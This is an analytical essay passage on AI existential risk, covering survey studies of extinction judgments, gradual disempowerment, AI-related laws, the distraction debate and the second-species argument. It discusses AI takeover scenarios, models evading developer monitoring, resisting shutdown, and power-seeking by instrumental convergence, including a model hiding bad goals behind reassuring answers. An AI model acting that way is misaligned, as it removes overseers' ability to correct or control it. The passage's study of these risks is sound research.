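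Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He expected most people to disagree, because the 99% war accounts for most of the deaths. With eight billion people alive, it would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill another 80 million. But civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for a billion more. If all of that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second. The 80 million survivors of the 99% war could in time produce the rest of that history, whereas extinction would prevent it.

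His judgment depends on the survivors recovering. If they could never recover, the war would already have been an existential catastrophe, and the deaths of the last 80 million people would add much less to the loss.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's view. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. They dropped the word "peace" because it has pleasant associations, and "nuclear war" because the kind of catastrophe didn't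 matter.

In the British sample of 1,251 people, 257 saw this plain version, and 213 of them gave the expected ranking. Only 50 of those 213, or 23%, thought the difference between 80% and 100% was the greater one, so most answered as Parfit had predicted.

Other participants saw altered versions. In one the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, utopian version, humanity would go on to a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans, and the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk reduction as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one, among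 those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the victims' immediate suffering and neglect what comes later. The results for the zebras and the reminder fit that explanation in both countries. The sterilization results fit it less well, because the rise among Americans from 19% to 29% was not statistically significant.

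The utopian version is harder to interpret because it supplied new facts as well as a new emphasis. Participants learned that humanity would recover and that the future would be wonderful, whereas the average person in a separate American sample expected a future about as good as the present. Someone who sees little loss in the plain version and an enormous one in the utopian version may be reasoning well from different premises. Nearly all the existential risk supporters shared Parfit's view, but this doesn't show that thinking about the subject leads people to it. People who already hold the view may be the ones who take up the cause.

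*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between calling extinction bad and treating it as unlike other problems. Between 66% and 70% of participants in its American and Chinese surveys said extinction within the next century would be bad. But when asked to rank eight societal issues, Americans on average put reducing extinction risk sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

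Coleman and colleagues also tried to make the stakes more vivid. They asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, then asked the same question about the whole world. This lowered the median answer for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but when participants weighed extinction against healthcare, schools and other issues, their priorities stayed about the same. A 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change those priorities either.

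The case for a separate category therefore rests on a judgment that most people don't make unprompted. That doesn't settle whether Parfit was right, since most people could be mistaken about the ethics of extinction.

### If future people don't count

Some philosophers reject that judgment. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who never come to exist lose nothing, so the 10¹⁶ people whose lives extinction would prevent are not its victims. James Lenman, whom Bostrom mentions, argues that it largely doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon. The American public may lean slightly the other way. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, answers averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

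The usual reply is that extinction by catastrophe would also kill everyone now alive. Eight billion deaths are reason enough to prevent it, whatever one thinks about people who don't exist yet. Bostrom similarly argues that if we have a strong reason to prevent a disaster that would kill many people, we presumably have an even stronger reason to prevent one that would kill everyone.

The reply gives a good reason to care about extinction. Lowering the probability of everyone's death by one percentage point would save 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million lives in expectation, and few public policies can save that many. But the reply doesn't support Bostrom's larger claims. He valued a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives, but by this calculation it is worth 80.

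The reply also does little to justify treating existential risk as a separate category. If only the deaths of living people matter, a war that kills 99% of them is 99% as bad as one that kills everyone, so extinction differs from other disasters only in degree. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would deserve equal attention if it were ten times as likely. The reply also doesn't apply to existential catastrophes in which nobody dies early, such as a permanent loss of control to machines that keep people comfortable.

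The gap between extinction and a war that kills 99% of people reappears if something besides individual lives is at stake. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases the ethics of such questions on a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope for a more just society. Survivors of the war could resume the project, but nobody could after extinction. Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us.

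These reasons don't require anyone to count unborn people as victims, and they seem closer to how most people think. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the strongest reasons people gave against extinction were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. These reasons give extinction a special status, but not the overwhelming priority that Bostrom's arithmetic gives it, and nobody can say how many present lives the human project is worth.

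### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh accepts that an existential catastrophe is a different kind of outcome from other AI harms, but objects to the common assumption that it must also have a different kind of cause. Many writers expect one sudden event, usually caused by a superintelligence, a view she calls the decisive hypothesis. She quotes Toby Ord, for whom a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

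Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller AI harms build up and wear down society's resilience until an event that a healthier society might have survived causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total may do irreversible damage. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* similarly argues that existential disasters in general may come from interacting vulnerabilities that would each look too minor to notice alone.

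To show how this could happen, Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, a method from engineering and ecology. It treats the world as a network of parts that affect one another and follows a disturbance through four stages.

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model that other systems rely on.
2. The effects travel along the connections. She gives the example of a trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.
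3. The effects grow as they spread. One system's mistake becomes another's input, or the disturbance travels round a loop and comes back larger.
4. The network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

She focuses on the economy, politics and the military, three parts of the global system that affect one another. In one political feedback loop she describes, a government uses AI to increase surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round further weakens democratic institutions.

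Her main illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy.

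Then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail under conditions they weren't built for. Countries absorbed in their own crises cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

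When the same method is applied to a hostile superintelligence, the disturbance has one source and reaches every part of the system, and nothing counteracts it. Extra computing power makes the machine more capable, which helps it acquire still more. In the perfect storm, by contrast, many ordinary AI systems each disturb their own part of society, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

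Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the world recovered. Interconnection also makes it easier to send help to the places that are harmed.

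Kasirzadeh doesn't explain why the survivors would never rebuild. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom suggests a few possible reasons, such as the loss of a resource needed for rebuilding, or a discovery that lets tiny groups destroy civilization whenever it revives. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes engineered pathogens, which might be developed into such an explanation, but it ends with only "the potential for irreversible collapse". The scenario is a plausible account of how AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, but it is incomplete as an account of an existential one. She calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis, and allows for a weaker version that concerns catastrophic risk instead.

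### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to existential catastrophe that does not require a collapse. The paper examines how people keep the economy, culture and the state working in their interests. Voting and consumer choice are the visible means, but people also have a less visible influence because these systems have always needed them. A company that mistreats its workers may lose them, and a government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers cannot ignore them entirely.

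If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people to do it. People can then lose influence without any machine plotting against them. Losing influence in one area also leads to losses in others. For instance, firms that earn money without workers can use it to influence politics, and the resulting laws can speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with machines but may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need to live, which could end in extinction.

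This explains why people don't recover, which is hard to explain in the perfect storm scenario. They would have to take power back from systems that no longer depend on their labor, taxes or consent. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this loss of power might be hard to see, because people could keep formal authority after their decisions no longer made a difference.

But they also warn that dependence on machines need not lead to disempowerment. Current data fall well short of showing that it has. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, looks at disempowerment in individual conversations and treats Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and structural. It suggests an early step between the two. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams win because they are more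 efficient, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally in charge. The study also notes that deferring to an AI isn't bad in itself.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the slow scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks history makes this unlikely. He cites Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, who compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. People also respond to what they expect. A rumor can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, and fear of advanced AI could likewise provoke major conflict before such AI arrives.

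The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and assumes that society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. But Jedlička is right that neither account gives much reason to expect resistance to fail. Resistance would not necessarily make people safer, however, because a society that split violently over AI might be the fragile one Kasirzadeh describes. Jedlička's argument therefore makes the slow scenarios harder to predict, but not clearly less dangerous.

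### Outcome and cause

The grid still works despite these challenges because it classifies outcomes. A biased medical algorithm harms particular patients, and that harm keeps its place on the grid even if the distrust it caused helps to bring down a government years later. Permanent disempowerment belongs in the last box however slowly it happens. Bostrom never required an existential catastrophe to be sudden, and one of his four classes of existential risk in 2002, "whimpers", covered civilizations that lose what we value "gradually but irrevocably".

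It is much harder to sort causes in the same way. The same cyberattack on a power grid could be a bad week for one society and the end of another. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a severe worldwide shock this century is 20%. If society is resilient, the chance that the shock leads to permanent collapse might be 0.5%, and if years of smaller harms have weakened society, it might be 5%. The existential risk is then

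0.20 × 0.005 = 0.001 in the resilient society, and

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 in the weakened one.

The smaller harms have raised the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, although none of them was existential and the shock is no more likely than before. Someone who studied only superintelligence would miss the whole increase. Harms differ in how much they add to existential risk, though, and Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that every social harm has existential implications. Anyone who says a particular harm raises existential risk still has to show by how much.

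The causes also require different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control to prevent a decisive catastrophe, with international monitoring of advanced AI, modeled on the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. She recommends many separate bodies to prevent an accumulative one, each watching its own sector and sharing what it finds, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

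Bostrom's argument about trial and error applies fully only to sudden catastrophes. If harms build up over decades, people can observe the early ones and correct course, so ordinary regulation of bias, fraud and surveillance helps prevent the catastrophe. But they can do this only before the harms reach the threshold, and Kasirzadeh lists finding reliable warning signs of that threshold as an unsolved problem.

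## How laws and public debate use the distinction

Lawmakers need definitions that officials and courts can apply, and a phrase like "most of humanity's prospects" is hard to apply. Three laws in force separate extreme risks from ordinary ones, but each draws the line in a different place. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, a US federal law, covers worldwide disasters of every kind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models.

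| Law | Term | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US act of 2022 | Existential risk | Human extinction |
| US act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or a setback to civilization worldwide |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | A significant impact on the EU market, with no minimum number of victims |

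### The federal act of 2022

In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which is the narrow sense of the term. Under this definition, a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count only as a global catastrophic risk, in the same class as a pandemic from which humanity recovered.

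The act also sets a much lower bar for "global catastrophic and existential threats", which include any threat that may cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. Read literally, this puts a cyberattack that could wreck power grids in the same category as an asteroid. The act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, and accidental or intentional threats from emerging technologies, but they don't name AI.

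The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on these risks every ten years. The U.S. Code requires each report to include expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out an assessment under the act for the research organization RAND. The first report was due in December 2023 and the next is due in 2033, a long gap given how fast AI is changing. These provisions place no duties on AI companies.

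### California's 50 people

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported, and it took effect the following January. It applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that the number of victims is only part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

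- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Extinction would kill all eight billion people alive, which is 160 million times the threshold of 50 people. The billion-dollar threshold is roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An incident just over either threshold would be local on Bostrom's grid. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly analyzed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

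The definition's thresholds are low, but all the harm must come from a single incident. A biased medical algorithm that harmed thousands of patients one at a time would not count. Gradual disempowerment might never count either, since people could lose control of their future without any incident. SB 53 covers harms far smaller than extinction but leaves out some routes to an existential catastrophe.

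Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The threshold for these reports is even lower, since a single injury is enough if the developer has lost control of the model. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is injured, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

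### Europe's systemic risk

The EU AI Act sets a threshold for computing power but not for casualties. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The presumption is easy to apply because developers know how much computing they used, but the size of a training run is only an indirect measure of danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had assumed that the rules would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

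"Systemic risk" covers many kinds of harm. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, mentions help with weapons and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. It describes a chain reaction whose effects reach "up to an entire city", which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

The EU's code of practice is more selective. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their obligations under the act, though not the only one. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign agree to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is close to what writers on existential risk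 fear, but under this definition the loss need not be permanent or cause any deaths.

The code does mention irreversibility, as one of several "contributing characteristics" that help to identify a systemic risk. The essential characteristics include a significant impact on the EU market. Permanent disempowerment would surely have such an impact, but a wave of fraud might too. The code does not require that humanity be unable to recover, which is the most important element of the philosophical definitions.

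### Why regulators draw low lines

Nobody could enforce a rule that applied only to extinction, so regulators have to act on earlier events that they can observe. One reason California's legislature gives for incident reporting is that it lets the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. A model that escaped its developer's control and stole money would reveal a failure that could be much worse in a more capable model.

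Low casualty thresholds also make agreement easier. A legislator who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction can still vote for a law against AI-assisted nerve gas. Checking whether an incident caused 50 casualties doesn't require deciding what humanity's potential is or how much unborn people matter.

But such thresholds are a poor guide to the size of the existential risk. An AI-assisted cyberattack could cost a billion dollars without making extinction any more likely, and years without serious incidents would be weak evidence that a much more capable model was safe. A company could comply fully with SB 53 by publishing its framework, following it and making the required reports, and still build a system that its own staff considered a threat to humanity.

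Members of Congress want to give the government more power than that. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 Transformer article, describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The power to limit that growth comes closest to addressing I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, because it concerns the pace of improvement and does not require that anyone has been harmed.

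### A statement and a prospectus

Outside the law, people use the word "extinction" more freely. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The signatories committed themselves to very little. The statement gives no probability, describes no way in which AI might kill everyone and recommends no policy. People who put the risk at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it. Signing was also compatible with building more powerful AI, which several signatories continued to do. But the statement does show that they thought the risk of literal extinction was worth serious effort. Its brevity probably helped to collect signatures.

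Anthropic warned investors about existential risk in a document with legal consequences. On June 1, 2026, the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration to sell shares to the public, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. In late September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported on warnings planned for the prospectus, including that AI might resist being shut down. The public filing followed on October 26. In it, Anthropic told investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

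Companies selling shares in the United States must disclose their risks to investors. Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words in the section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. The risks listed include harms from runaway AI and the departure of key employees.

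The State of AI, a website, argues that this warning differs from Anthropic's earlier ones because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors, whereas its earlier talk of existential risk did the company little harm and helped its reputation for caution. This argument has some merit, but liability also gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of, since shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one that never materialized. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic considered the possibility too serious to omit, but poor evidence of how likely the company thinks it is. Some of its employees have given much more informative estimates.

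The filing is also about harm to shareholders rather than to humanity. It warns them that if models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, the resulting incidents and regulation "could adversely affect our business".

### The objection that extinction is a distraction

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made this case with two colleagues in March 2023. They were responding to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that the harms come from what people and companies do with automated systems now, including exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

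*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects similar objections from the press. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the erosion of privacy. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that dwelling on the idea of AI destroying humanity, which she thinks very unlikely, distracts from more important things. As Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg took a similar position. He represented an AI company and played down fears of extinction, which doesn't fit the common suspicion that such companies promote those fears to avoid scrutiny.

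Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 so that he could criticize the company freely, ranked the dangers in the opposite order. When CNN asked him that month about Gebru's warnings, he said her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

Hinton was comparing how bad the outcomes would be, and few of his critics would dispute that extinction is worse than a biased hiring program. They object that the biased program exists while the takeover may never happen, and that time spent on one problem is unavailable for the other. The dispute is therefore partly about how likely a takeover is and partly about whether attention to one problem reduces attention to the other. If Kasirzadeh is right that smaller harms can build up into an existential catastrophe, some of the same work would address both.

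Loose language makes the dispute worse. Swoboda and colleagues note that in *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini criticizes the focus on existential risk but doesn't clearly separate lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. Yoshua Bengio, who worries about existential risk, uses "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably.

### The premises of the distraction argument

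Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; it leads technology executives to dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation; it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.

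The argument's conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. This follows if the premises are true, so whether the argument succeeds depends on them. For each claimed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it made people want to invest and made some of them worry. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, as wealthy industries usually are. The tobacco and energy industries used their influence to play down the dangers of their products, so it would be odd for the technology industry to exaggerate the dangers of its own.

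The evidence that companies steer discussion towards future risks is weak. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline. Among politicians, Governor Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

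The second premise is that attention is fixed, so more for one danger means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that concern about extinction may also make people think about AI's other risks. They cite search trends and the continued funding of AI ethics organizations as signs that interest in present harms has held steady or grown. They accept that some distraction is possible, because priorities sometimes conflict. For instance, removing biased material from training data might greatly improve fairness without helping to prevent an AI takeover. They conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported".

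That verdict seems right about the evidence the critics have offered, but it is less certain than it sounds. Later events have weakened the political examples. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and later that year Newsom signed SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk. Interest in present harms has held steady, but it might have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter calling for a pause, so he is not a neutral judge, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

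### What the survey experiments tested

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the objection. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis after seeing the data.

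In one study, some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, and others read headlines about its benefits. Participants then said how concerned they were about various risks.

Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which suggests that reading about extinction doesn't distract people from other harms. They were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

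This is better evidence than either side had before, because the researchers controlled what each participant read. It still covers only part of the objection, because participants can say they are very worried about both bias and extinction without having to choose between them. The survey by Coleman and colleagues, which made people rank societal issues against each other, is closer to the choices that governments face. Reading a few headlines is also different from hearing about extinction for years.

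Budgets and legislative time are more limited than people's capacity to worry. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on AI takeover cannot give the same million to research on bias, and a legislature can debate only so many bills in a session. To test whether attention to existential risk draws resources away from other AI harms, researchers would have to track grants, staff and bills over several years and estimate what would have happened without that attention.

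Recent European lawmaking shows how hard it would be to make that estimate. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, and these rules address many of the harms that concern the critics. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the EU postponed them in 2026, after the rules on systemic risk had begun to apply in August 2025. The critics might have predicted that the rules on systemic risk would come first. But companies that wanted to avoid the extra costs had reasons to seek a delay that were unrelated to extinction.

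The experiments also don't show why AI companies talk about extinction. A company might simultaneously fear its product, enjoy the impression of power that the fear creates, and hope for rules that burden its smaller competitors. Surveys of newspaper readers cannot separate these motives, but internal documents might, or a record of which laws each company supported in public and lobbied against in private.

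## The argument from human dominance over other species

The 2023 statement about extinction gave no reason to think AI could cause it. The reason people most often give is a comparison with other animals. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but gorillas live where people let them live, because people are more intelligent. If people build something more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the gorillas' position.

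### The short version

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set the argument out in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024). Slightly rearranged, it runs:

1. Humans control what happens to other species. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
2. Humans have this control because of their superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI will surpass humans in cognitive abilities.
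4. So control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of the future's value will go with it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem". In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines, and doesn't rule it out. In 2015 Bostrom asked why chimpanzees haven't flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this even better.

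The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) reduces the argument to two lines: AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and "That's scary." Carlsmith likes the intuition behind the argument but calls it "very far from airtight logic". He is right about the logic, because the premise assumes that AGIs would be more powerful than humans, which longer versions of the argument try to establish.

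The conclusion of the four-step version doesn't follow either. The second step explains a single case, which isn't enough to establish a general law. Oxygen helps to explain why a fire spread through a house, but it doesn't follow that any house with more oxygen will burn. Human intelligence may have led to control only in combination with other things, such as hunger, ambition, hands and a habit of cooperating. The fourth step also joins two claims, one that humans would lose control and the other that the outcome would be bad, but machines that took control could run the world well.

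### What the short version leaves out

The step from intelligence to loss of control depends on three more premises. The AI systems must act as agents, meaning they pursue goals instead of merely answering questions. Their goals must conflict with ours. And their cognitive advantage must give them enough power to win the conflict.

Richard Ngo, who calls this the "second species" argument, supplies all three in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). His premises are roughly these:

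1. People will build AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will be misaligned with what people want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo adds that the last premise depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, how tightly people constrain those systems, and how well countries cooperate. He is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third, and the second, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

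The argument needs all four premises, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). At 50% each, it falls to about 6%. These figures cover only this route to disaster, and Ngo says there are others, such as AI-assisted weapons.

He also worries that he relied too heavily on anthropomorphism in his discussion of goals. He writes that humans succeeded because they had a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence. This is a bigger concession than it may seem, because gorillas lost out to animals that were clever and also wanted land, food and children. Evolution gave humans both the intelligence and the wants, so we cannot tell from human history what equally intelligent animals without those wants would have done.

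### Whether the machines will be agents

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), Grace made the fullest case for doubting the second premise. She describes a range of systems, from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also works the windows, to a machine that will buy up research laboratories and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Only systems close to the far end are dangerous in the way the argument requires, because only they seize every opportunity to advance their goals.

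Grace sees no clear economic pressure to go that far. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways, and AI buyers may have the same preference. She adds that goals must be long-term to be dangerous. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend time accumulating resources. Eric Drexler raised a related doubt in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arguing that AI could automate AI research without a central self-improving agent.

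The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, replies that people will build agents because agents are profitable and interesting to make. Personal assistants, trading systems and military robots work better when they can act for themselves. His prediction has held, since AI companies now run their models as agents on long tasks. But an agent that spends a day fixing software and then stops is still very different from the thermostat with the mining empire. Sales of AI agents don't show whether training pushes systems in that direction.

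### The orthogonality thesis

The third premise, the conflict of goals, usually rests on the two theses of Bostrom's that Kasirzadeh discusses. The first is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), traces this idea to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume. He gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

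The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that it might understand the trouble and not care, because nobody designed its goal to take that trouble into account.

Russell makes the stronger case in this exchange, but the thesis itself is weak. It covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. A child could in principle grow up to care only about postage stamps, but this is too unlikely for parents to worry about.

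The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual examples assume an outdated kind of machine. In one of these, from Russell, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumors so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the case to the language model GPT-4o, it refused, and its response described the aim as saving lives without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad had not mentioned that constraint, and the model supplied it from what it had learned about people.

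The exchange shows that a carelessly worded request need not end in a massacre. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because the model was describing its conduct in an imaginary situation, and a system with bad goals would have good reason to give the same reassuring answer. Thorstad accepts that such a system would be unlikely to announce its plans.

### Instrumental convergence

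With his second thesis, Bostrom lists intermediate goals that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and more resources. The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that many if not all such goals are forms of power.

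A toy case shows the appeal of the idea that an agent usually does better by keeping its options open, whatever it wants. An agent has two buttons. The first lets it choose later between outcomes A and B, and the second leads straight to outcome C. If nobody knows what the agent wants, and each outcome is assumed equally likely to be its favorite, the probability that the first button suits it better is 2/3. If there are 99 outcomes behind the first button and only one behind the second, such as being switched off, the probability is 99/100.

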